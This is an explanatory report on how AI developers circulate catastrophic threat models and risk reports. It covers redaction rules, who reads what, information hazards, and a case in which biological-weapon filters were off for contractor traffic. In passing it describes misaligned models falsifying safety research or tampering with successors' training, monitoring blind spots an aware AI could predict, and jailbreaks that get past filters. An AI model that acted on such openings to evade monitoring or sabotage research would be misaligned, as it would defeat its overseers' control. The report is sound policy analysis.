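# Who inside and outside an AI lab should see its catastrophic threat models

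## What is a catastrophic threat model, and who might read it?

A catastrophic threat model describes how an AI system could lead to a specific catastrophe, including who or what would cause it, by which steps, and what could prevent it. Companies that build the most capable AI write these descriptions, test their AI models against them, and use the results to decide what to release and with which safeguards. They publish some of the material and share the rest only with readers they choose. Deciding who should see what is hard because a precise description of how an attack could succeed may help an attacker, but it also lets an engineer, a director or a regulator notice the company's mistakes.

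Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out voluntary rules for catastrophic risk at the company, which develops the Claude models. It describes threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats" and commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers the threat models, the evidence on the AI models' capabilities, the safeguards and the company's judgment of the remaining risk, so the threat models are only one part of the document that people argue about sharing.

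### Which catastrophes companies cover

Every large developer lists chemical and biological weapons among its catastrophic threats. Anthropic treats known and novel weapons separately. For known weapons, it worries about a model that significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make them. For novel weapons, it worries about a model that can do the work of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The scarcity of these specialists is now the main barrier to a weapon at least as destructive as Covid-19.

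The next category is misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. A misaligned system acts on aims that its developers did not intend. If a company relies on such a system to write code and run safety research, the system could falsify that research or tamper with the training of its successors, making a later catastrophe more likely. Automated AI research is a separate worry, mainly because it could let every other threat develop faster than the safeguards against it. Anthropic's threshold is either a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that probably stems from automation.

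The lists differ on severe cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks cybersecurity alongside biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the omission odd, though he understood the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough.

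Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains how the company selects threats. It looks for high expected damage (the probability of each harm times its size, added up), a clear role for AI beyond what other technology already allows, and a scenario that is plausible given the historical record. It gives extra weight to threats that come with little warning. Anthropic has set nuclear and radiological weapons aside for now because those attackers are held back by access to materials, whereas knowledge could do much more to speed up a chemical or biological programme. This makes biological threat models awkward to circulate, since a good one could give attackers some of the knowledge they lack.

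### Five kinds of content

A risk report contains five kinds of content: the scenario, the evidence on capability, the safeguards and their known gaps, the judgment of remaining risk, and the decision taken. The February report's chapter on known chemical and biological weapons shows that each kind has different effects when people outside the company read it.

In that chapter's public and quite general scenario, individuals or small groups with limited resources use a model to obtain a weapon. Anthropic says this would probably take months and dozens of questions to the model, so the company worries most about jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) that keep working throughout a project. A scenario becomes more sensitive as its author names the steps at which attackers fail.

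Evidence on capability comes from tests. In one trial that Anthropic describes, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25% on an expert rubric, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, give or take 13 points. The ratio of about 2.5 is an estimate of misuse uplift, the extra chance of success that a tool or piece of information gives an attacker. The estimate is rough because the rubric scored written plans rather than the chance of carrying them out, and every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2.8 as the level that would call for stronger safeguards. The result was below that level, but Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them. Readers can learn all this and dispute the method without seeing any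 of the plans.

The chapter's pages on safeguards contain several redactions, which are passages removed before a given reader sees the document. All were made on grounds of public safety, and one subsection is missing entirely. The descriptions of the scenario and the test results carry no redaction notices. Anthropic still discloses some details about safeguards, for instance that one life sciences company may hold up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters that block dangerous answers.

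Information about gaps in safeguards also becomes less sensitive over time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological-weapon filters did not run on contractor traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026. A description of the gap would have shown people a way around the filters while it was open, but after it closed, the description was mostly useful to people asking how the company could have missed it for eleven months.

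The judgment is the company's conclusion about how much risk is left. In February Anthropic called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". A rating alone is of little use to an attacker or a critic, but the reasoning behind it is more useful to the critic. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims and then lists ways they could be wrong, so a reader can say exactly where the argument fails. A company can also publish a judgment with almost nothing else. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

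The last part is the decision to release, delay, restrict or carry on. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered a judgment and a decision from the August report. Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and it did not plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one. Decisions are sensitive mostly for commercial reasons, but when a lab doesn't explain them, outsiders have to guess. In this case, thezvi could only suggest that the model might be too specialised to sell, or too dangerous.

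A company therefore needs to decide which readers can see each passage of its threat model. If it treats the document as a single unit, it will either publish details that help attackers or withhold judgments and decisions that would help almost no one but its critics.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has a model named L4 and writes eight sentences about biological misuse. Square brackets stand for details that a real document would contain.

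| Invented sentence | Kind of content | Could it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| A small group with some laboratory training could use L4 to plan an attack with a known pathogen. | Scenario | No. The general idea is already public. |
| Such groups usually fail at [a named step], and L4 would probably get them past it. | Scenario | Yes. The attacker learns where to spend effort. |
| In a two-day trial, volunteers with L4 scored twice as high on a planning exercise as volunteers with only the internet. | Capability | Barely. The attacker learns that L4 is worth trying. |
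| L4 gave its most accurate help when testers asked in [a named way]. | Capability | Yes. |
| A filter screens conversations with L4 and blocks dangerous answers. | Safeguards | No. The first refusal gives this away. |
| The filter misses one dangerous request in ten, nearly all of them in [a named format]. | Safeguards | Yes, more than any other sentence. |
| We judge the remaining risk to be low. | Judgment | No. |
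| We will release L4 in March and repair the filter in May. | Decision | Slightly. Anyone who also knows the format gets a deadline. |

Most of the dangerous information is in the brackets. Without the name of the format, a director still learns that the filter misses one request in ten and that the company plans to release the model two months before the repair, which is enough to object. But a specialist needs the bracketed words to check whether the one-in-ten figure is right, or how easily an attacker would stumble on the format.

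Removing the whole sentence about missed requests does far more damage than removing the bracket. The remaining text describes a filter and a low risk. Its mention of a repair might puzzle a careful reader, but nothing shows how bad the fault is. This redaction is material, meaning that a competent reader who saw the removed text might reach a different conclusion about the risk.

The last column would be different for a misaligned system, because the adversary is the model. A description of which actions staff do and don't monitor is of limited use to a terrorist, but it could matter if the model read it. Anthropic's August report nevertheless includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment.

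### Who could read it

Eight groups have some claim to see the document, or parts of it.

- The risk team writes it and needs every word. Its members can fix what they find, but they are also marking their own work.

- The rest of the staff know things that the risk team doesn't. An engineer who maintains a stream of traffic can see that a filter described as universal does not run there. Staff can also raise an alarm, or refuse to go along. They are numerous, which makes a leak more likely.

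- Directors can question the executives and, if they have the authority and the nerve, hold up a release.

- Outside reviewers are organisations independent of the company that read non-public material and report on it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, did this for the evaluation group METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review and did neither.

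- Governments can compare a scenario with secret intelligence about real attackers, prepare an emergency response, and enforce the law. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying pathways and share them with policymakers, along with proposals for detecting them early.

- Rival companies may have the same hole in their own safeguards and could close it. They could also learn a good deal about a competitor's methods.

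- Defenders are the people who would have to stop or contain an attack outside the company, such as vaccine developers, firms that screen orders for synthetic DNA, and network security teams. They need the scenario much more than they need the rating.

- The public includes journalists, academics, customers and voters, who can criticise the reasoning and press for changes. It also includes the attackers, and no one can vet it.

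Some of these groups already receive related material. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and states that it passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners where appropriate. A threat model covers what people could try next rather than what they have already tried, which makes it harder to check and, at its most specific, more useful to someone who hasn't yet had the idea.

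### Ways to circulate it, and what to weigh

Under broad circulation, a company shares a document except for any part it has a stated reason to withhold. Under restricted circulation, it shares the document only with readers who need it for a defined task. The two rules can produce the same result for an easy passage, but they differ on doubtful ones because broad circulation requires the company to justify a redaction, while restricted circulation requires the reader to justify a request.

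Tiered access gives different groups versions of the same document with different amounts removed. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) was an early case. Its public version omitted passages that the company thought would increase misuse or reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic's technical employees and METR could read all of those passages, and the company asked METR whether the cuts were appropriate. Someone still has to decide, for each tier, whether doubtful passages are included or removed by default.

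The main reason to withhold a threat model is misuse uplift, meaning how much reading the document would help an attacker. This is separate from the uplift the AI model itself provides, so a report on a very dangerous model may still teach an attacker nothing. Uplift from the document should be measured against what the attacker already knows or could find out by trying the model. Whatever the estimate, a company cannot take back what it has published, though it can share the document with more readers later.

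Employee buy-in is staff's willingness to support the company's safety decisions because they have seen the reasons and had a chance to contest them. Employees who see only the rating have to take it on trust, and they may work around a safeguard if nobody has explained its purpose.

External scrutiny is review by people who do not answer to the company. Its value depends on which passages they see, since reviewers who aren't told about the known gaps can check whether an argument is consistent but not whether it is true.

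Regulatory access means public authorities can see enough to enforce the rules and prepare for an emergency. A regulator may have powers to demand documents or impose penalties that no reviewer has, but it needs to know what to ask for. If it has only the public version of the L4 assessment, with the missed requests redacted, it has no reason to ask about the filter before March.

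## Who sees these assessments at AI companies today?

Anthropic has unusually detailed written rules on who may read its risk reports. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 8, 2026, gives at least 200 employees the full reports, the rest of the staff nearly everything, and the public a version with more removed. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. Other developers name fewer readers in writing, although some show outsiders more than their own rules require.

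### Anthropic's readers

Internal specialists assess the risks and write a draft. They ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and usually consult trusted outside experts too. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the training or release it concerns can go ahead.

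Anthropic commits to sharing the unredacted final report with "a large number" of employees, which it defines as at least 200. Everyone else with regular clearance, the company's ordinary level of access, receives a minimally redacted version. Anthropic has no written rule on how it chooses who gets the unredacted version. Those employees could all come from the teams that built the safeguards, and would then know less about the less familiar parts of the company than a mixed group would.

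The report also goes to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. Both receive the decision and the internal feedback with it. The feedback may be the most useful part, since directors can see from it where staff disagreed with the draft. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer send these documents after they have approved the report. In the L4 example, directors would learn about the March release after management had decided on it, so they would have to overturn a decision rather than withhold consent.

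The one exception is when Anthropic concludes that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, but carries on because its own models add little to the danger that rivals' models already create. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This argument is the most open to wishful thinking by a company that wants to keep going, so requiring their approval makes sense.

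The public version comes last, and it can describe Anthropic's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15. thezvi thought that lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now felt long. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has already analysed in public. Without that rule, outsiders could wait up to six months to hear about such a model.

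### What Anthropic can remove

The policy lists four grounds for redaction:

- Legal obligations, such as export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties.
- Intellectual property, including trade secrets and technical details of models and training methods.
- Public safety, where someone could exploit the information to cause harm.
- The privacy of individuals.

Of Anthropic's four listed grounds for redaction, public safety is the one that covers misuse uplift, though national security restrictions may overlap with it. The other grounds protect the company or particular people. Embarrassment isn't listed, but Anthropic says its reasons "include but are not limited to" these four. It has made a general promise to keep redactions to a minimum, both for the public and for regular-clearance staff.

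Anthropic's earlier grounds for withholding text were narrower. Its 2025 pilot report gave only two, misuse and commercial secrecy. The second applied only where text would reveal sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit", so a trade secret could stay in the public text if readers had enough to gain from it. Anthropic used nearly the same words in February 2026 when it announced a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The current ground for intellectual property has no public benefit test, and the balance between the company's interests and the public's comes up only later, as a question for outside reviewers.

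Anthropic must say when it has redacted something from the public version. It also aims to give a brief reason for each redaction, but warns that many reasons will have to be very general. The contents page of the February 2026 report lists one item only as "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on protection levels and another on the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model). Readers can tell that something is missing and roughly where it was, but not what it was about. The duty to disclose covers only the public version, so an engineer with regular clearance has no written guarantee of a notice where a passage has been removed.

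Anthropic considers a report "significantly redacted" if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk, so that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". This test is harder to meet than the one for a material redaction, because the reader must be unable to form a worthwhile opinion. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare that a report meets the definition. Anthropic expects employees who have read the full text to speak up if they think it does.

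The definition matters because it is half of the trigger for mandatory outside review. Anthropic must commission a full review, with public commentary, only when both of these conditions hold:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
- The report is significantly redacted.

Neither condition mentions biological weapons. Suppose L4 is good at assisting with biology but mediocre at AI research, and the L4 report leaves out the sentence about missed requests. The redaction could hide the most important fact in the document, but the policy would not require an outsider to look at it. That would happen only if Anthropic chose to arrange it or the Trust requested it. The Trust can ask for a public or private review of any report or section, but it did not do so for the August report.

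When a full review does happen, the reviewers see more than most of the staff. Anthropic can withhold from them only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and it rules out redacting a passage merely because it is sensitive or might leak. Employees with regular clearance have no equivalent guarantee against redactions.

### How the rules have changed

Under the older system in version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic wrote separate reports on what a model could do and how well the safeguards worked. Staff with regular clearance received summaries, and a smaller group saw a minimally redacted text. Anthropic promised to release key information about evaluation and deployment to everyone else, without the sensitive details, according to the version log on its website (Anthropic, 2026). A company can keep that kind of promise while publishing very little of its reasoning.

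Version 3.0 replaced this in February 2026 with the risk report, which must connect the threats, evidence and safeguards to an overall judgment. Internal access was also widest under this version, because Anthropic committed to sharing the unredacted report with all regular-clearance staff. Version 3.2, in April, gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

Version 3.4 then narrowed internal access, so the full text now goes to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff. It also requires Anthropic to disclose each public redaction, which the company says it had already done in the February report. Anthropic says it restricted the full text because some information may be "both material to our risk assessment and highly sensitive", especially as the company grows. That worry is fair, since a secret is hard to keep among thousands of people.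 But it also means that Anthropic expects some of the passages it withholds from ordinary staff to be material. Those employees may reach a different view of the risk from colleagues who have read everything, and neither group will necessarily know why.

### What the August report left out

Anthropic's August 2026 report runs to 186 pages, and its introduction lists the scope and transparency of redactions among the policy changes since February. Anthropic gave a copy of its Claude Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft chapter on misalignment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, Claude called the chapter candid and largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had completely removed one incident, which it described as among the most informative about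 the models' alignment. It argued that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version.

Anthropic printed the objection and called Claude's criticisms fair, but it did not restore the incident. The review should be weighed with caution because a Claude model was judging an assessment of Claude models, as it acknowledged, and 24 minutes is a short time even for an AI model. But it could compare the public text with Anthropic's internal records, which hardly anyone outside the company could do. After reading the report, thezvi thought moderately better of Anthropic, assuming the company was not silently leaving out the worst, and singled out the redacted incident as something that might be worse than what Anthropic published.

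Anthropic was more open about the monitoring of its own AI agents. It published sampling rates and acknowledged that the system had blind spots that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict, and that there were some simple ways to switch monitoring off. It also asked its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, and they did not mention them. Outsiders can therefore judge roughly how good the monitoring is. Full instructions for evading it would add little to that judgment, and a later model might come across them in its training data.

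The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public text put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private text gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

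The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it hid how close the call was, and that call affects who sees the assessment. An automation-driven doubling in the pace of AI progress would make a model "highly capable" and so meet half of the trigger for mandatory review. A faster research team does not automatically double the pace of progress. Still, METR saw the private evidence, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low and found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold. Knowing whether the estimate was 1.5 or 1.97 would not help a terrorist, but it would have been some of the most useful information in the document for someone deciding whether Anthropic owed the public an outside review.

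### Eleven months without filters

Publication can reveal safety gaps, such as the missing biological-weapon filters the report describes. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to provide human feedback by talking to its models and rating the answers. The filters did not cover this traffic for eleven months, during which roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

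The cause was a flag meant for internal use, which turned off the blocking of dangerous answers. The Next Web explained that it also turned off logging, so the exchanges never reached the people who review suspicious traffic. The vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in its threat models. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than just rate a fixed set of answers. Anthropic thought an attacker could probably have found work at one of the vendors before April 2026, for instance in red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave.

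After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found nothing clearly concerning and a handful that might have been dual-use, meaning the content could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

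This is moderately reassuring. The search covered all the traffic, but it relied on one model's ability to recognise a dangerous question, and a careful attacker would have tried to make the questions look ordinary. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised its assessment of the risk at the time of its February report, which had not considered the human-feedback platforms, from "very low" to "low".

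Publishing the February report did not reveal the gap, and circulating it internally did not close the gap quickly. Regular-clearance staff were entitled to the full report, yet the filters stayed off until April. A reader would have had to notice that a whole category of traffic was missing from the report, which is much harder than spotting a mistake in the text. Publication became useful later, because Anthropic's policy requires each report to describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from what the previous report had described, and a gap of this size clearly qualified. Since the February report was public, Anthropic had to correct an earlier judgment that outsiders could see, and they can now give less weight to its next "very low". thezvi concluded that if someone claimed to have got past Anthropic's filters, there was a good chance that they had gone around them rather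 than found a clever trick to get through.

Even with the gap closed, the disclosure gives attackers a hint to try contractor accounts at other companies, which may have the same gap. Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will check for them.

### What other companies have put in writing

Anthropic's competitors have their own frameworks, and most focus on who makes the decision rather than who reads the evidence. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information.

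Google DeepMind has its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Meta its *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025), xAI its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) and Microsoft its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025). All four companies and the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories agreed to be open with the public unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also agreed to share more detail with trusted parties, including their home governments, as appropriate.

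Companies revise these documents often, so the table shows what each had committed to by the date given, and later versions may differ.

| Company and text | Readers with a written claim | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 2026) | At least 200 employees (unredacted); all regular-clearance staff (minimally redacted); board and Trust; outside reviewers under two conditions; the public (redacted) | How Anthropic picks the 200; whether staff learn where passages are missing |
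| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group and leadership; a board committee, which can demand reports; employees (a summary on request); the public (results and reasoning for major releases, possibly redacted) | Whether any employee outside the review process can read the full reports; whether OpenAI must mark its redactions |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) | Internal governance bodies; governments, if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | Ordinary staff; company directors; a public version of each assessment |
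| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) | The teams involved and a leadership group that decides; the public (general information in model cards and papers) | Ordinary staff; company directors; any right for outsiders to see the full assessment |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) | The public (selected results, possibly redacted); outside testers and government agencies, which may get unredacted versions | Ordinary staff; company directors; when xAI must share anything unredacted |
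| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) | Executives responsible for AI governance; the public (capabilities, evaluations and risk rating) | Whether ordinary staff or directors see the assessment itself; outside reviewers |
| Zhipu AI, Seoul commitments (May 2024) | The public; trusted parties, including the home government | Every internal reader; how much detail anyone gets |

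The companies differ most in what they show ordinary employees. Microsoft and xAI let staff report concerns anonymously, but an employee who has never read the assessment may not know there is anything to report. OpenAI's summary on request is better, though a summary can easily omit a detail like a filter that misses one request in ten. Among these texts, only Anthropic's gives a substantial part of the workforce a right to the full document.

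OpenAI's board has a clear power to reverse a decision, and its committee has broad powers to ask for information, but the committee has to know what to ask for. Anthropic's directors automatically receive the report and the internal criticism, though management has already approved the report by then. Microsoft places its framework under general board oversight without saying which papers reach the board.

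Microsoft promises to publish information about a model's capabilities and risk rating while minimising information hazards and protecting commercial secrets. OpenAI and xAI likewise reserve the right to redact. None of the three commits in these texts to telling readers where it has redacted material, although Californian law now requires something similar for some documents. Unmarked redactions are worse than marked ones because readers can't dispute a redaction they don't know about.

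### What companies do in practice

Some companies do more than their written rules require. Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot exercise on the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave the results and said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies' redactions had not removed anything important to its conclusions. Neither Google's framework nor Meta's required such an exercise. METR's later reviews of Anthropic's August report were also voluntary, since Anthropic had not concluded that any of its models crossed the automated research threshold.

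Google has also published separate reports assessing particular models against its framework, starting with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025, along with test results for a range of models. A company that shares such information voluntarily can stop when the findings become uncomfortable, and outsiders may not notice for some time.

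The public record contains the least about failures. When The Next Web covered the filter gap in August 2026, it found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The other companies may have checked their contractor traffic and found that their filters were working, found a gap and not disclosed it, or never checked. Outsiders can't tell which from the companies' written rules.

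## How much would a wider readership help an attacker?

A company that removes a passage for public safety is predicting that someone would read it, understand it and do more harm as a result. That prediction is often doubtful, because an attacker may never open a 186-page report or may find nothing in it that isn't already on the open internet.

### How a document can help

The usual term, "information hazard", comes from philosophy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition is wide enough to cover a rival firm learning a trade secret as well as a terrorist learning a recipe, so a company that cites information hazards to justify a redaction still has to explain who would be harmed.

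Three of Bostrom's categories of information hazard fit threat models well. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a well-prepared reader can develop without further help. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to potent ideas or data, even if they are already public.

A threat model could therefore help an attacker in four ways:

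- It could supply a missing step. The attacker already has most of a plan and gets the rest from the document. This is usually a data hazard, though a skilled reader may need only the idea.

- It could rank the options. There are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to search for one that would work. The people who write a threat model have already done part of that search and thrown out the weak candidates.

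- It could point to a weak safeguard, such as the format that the filter on the invented L4 model misses.

- It could draw attention to a method that the attacker had never considered, using only facts that anyone could look up.

A threat model is not much use to the company unless it ranks its threats, but the ranking may also help an attacker. Bostrom noted that the better defenders get at concentrating on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. Anthropic's public explanation of why it worries more about biological weapons than nuclear ones is a mild example, because a newcomer might learn something from it but a biosecurity specialist would not.

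Secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom warned that an adversary who discovers a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Attackers who read a notice that a company has removed something about biological safeguards learn that there was something to remove. But they would probably have assumed so anyway, and a notice that gives only a general reason doesn't show them where to look.

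### The al-Qaeda memo

The standard example of an attention hazard is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote on April 15, 1999 to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these very dangerous weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them", because its opponents kept saying how worried they were that such weapons were easy to make.

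This quotation is worth checking because people repeat it so often. Cullison and Higgins described the computer in *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years of terrorism*, published in The Wall Street Journal in December 2001. According to the Associated Press' *Kabul computer revealed files by top al-Qaida officials* (2001), the newspaper had bought the computer from a looter in Kabul for $1,100 and said US officials had confirmed that the files were authentic. The AP's wording of the quotation differs only slightly from a longer extract that the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* takes from a later article by Cullison. The quotation holds up, although the AP said only that al-Zawahiri had apparently written the memo.

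His account of cause and effect is less certain. Al-Qaeda already had a committee for weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the group's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Combating Terrorism Center article suggests another possible prompt. In November 1997 William Cohen, then US defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Public alarm probably steered al-Qaeda's existing interest in such weapons towards biology.

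Peter Klein, a CBS producer who had covered bioterrorism, told WNYC's *Al-Qaeda Computer* (2002) that he got chills when he realised that "the enemy" meant reporters like him. But his programme on smallpox was meant to warn officials that doctors needed training to recognise the disease. He expected to broadcast the same reports in future, though he would no longer consider asking a scientist to show viewers how to carry out an attack.

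Attention to biological weapons did not get al-Qaeda very far towards making one. The programme had a proposed start-up budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004) lists some of its reading, including books from 1921, 1949 and 1964. Al-Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed. The microbiologist he found could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about money, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001 forced the group to abandon its laboratory.

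In *Al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan*, the US government's WMD Commission agreed with intelligence agencies' earlier assessment that al-Qa'ida had limited ability to cause mass casualties with such weapons. But it also concluded that the group's biological programme was further along than the agencies had first estimated.

The memo is decent evidence that stated fears can influence what attackers try, but it does little to show that this is enough for them to succeed. That is less comforting now than it was in 1999, because an AI model might do part of the job al-Zawahiri wanted a specialist for.

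### What the attacker could find anyway

The basic test for any passage is how much more harm attackers could do with it than without it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) sets the threshold for a high level of risk at information that adds significantly to what is already widely available.

Attention and technical help need separate estimates because attention affects how many groups try an attack, while technical help affects how likely each is to succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is the product of the two. If ten groups would try over some period, each with a one in a thousand chance of success, the expected number is 0.01. A document that attracts ten more equally capable groups raises it to 0.02, as does one that doubles every group's chance. A document that does both raises it to 0.04. In practice, people who hadn't thought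 of an attack until they read about it are probably less capable than those who were already trying, so attention alone should usually add less risk than this example suggests.

Lewis and colleagues compared dangerous information to pieces of a puzzle. One piece matters less when many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find matters most. That piece may be a practical skill rather than a scientific result. Information is also more hazardous when it can make up for something the attacker lacks, such as money or training.

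How much a wider readership would help also depends on who the attackers are. A company worried about a few sophisticated groups can share facts that are easy to discover, because those groups already know them or soon will. But if the concern is a large number of unsophisticated people, sharing even an easy fact can help them, because many would never have found it alone. Anthropic is worried about both. Its threat model for known weapons includes people with basic training, who could benefit from a clear summary of scattered public facts. Those who might attempt a novel weapon would gain little from a summary, but a promising new pathway could give them what they lack.

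Attackers can now ask an AI model instead of looking for a document, which makes it harder to judge how much a published report would help them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that about 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information from AI models despite the safeguards. If a model will already explain something, printing it in a risk report adds less. But the same model could also explain a technical report to a reader who would once have given up on it. Lewis and colleagues listed specialist jargon among the things that can keep a hazard obscure, but conceded that this protection might not last. Companies should not rely on it now that readers can ask a model to explain the jargon.

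Lewis and colleagues argued that uncertainty about the size of a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. They added that information which clarifies the hazard is therefore very valuable. Threat models are supposed to provide that information, so it is hard to apply the advice about caution to them mechanically.

### The test applied to a risk report

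A general scenario usually gives an attacker little help. Reading once more that a small group might use AI to make a biological weapon doesn't provide a better laboratory, more money or the missing skills. A scenario helps more when it explains which of several routes is the most promising, so Anthropic's plan to take such pathways to policymakers sets a sensible limit on who sees them.

Most evidence on capability is also safe to share, apart from the participants' plans and the methods that got the most dangerous help out of the model. Attackers could learn as much from one of the many public benchmark results as from a lab's score. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports its design, success rates and statistical methods in detail. Before publication, an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security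 experts assessed the possible risks and authorised its release. A company that withholds its headline scores on public safety grounds would need to explain why its tests are more dangerous than that study's.

By the counterfactual test, disclosing current gaps in safeguards helps attackers most, because they would otherwise have to find the gaps by trial and error. The L4 filter, for example, misses one dangerous request in ten. An attacker who doesn't know which format gets through, and whose requests resemble those in the company's tests, would get about nine refusals for every answer. Getting thirty answers would mean about 270 refusals, any of which might get the account closed. A sharp attacker would work out the format well before then, but someone who had already read which format gets through could avoid refusals entirely.

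Other gaps are hard to find even by trial and error. For example, while Anthropic's filters were off for contractors, an outsider testing the public version of Claude would have seen no sign of the gap.

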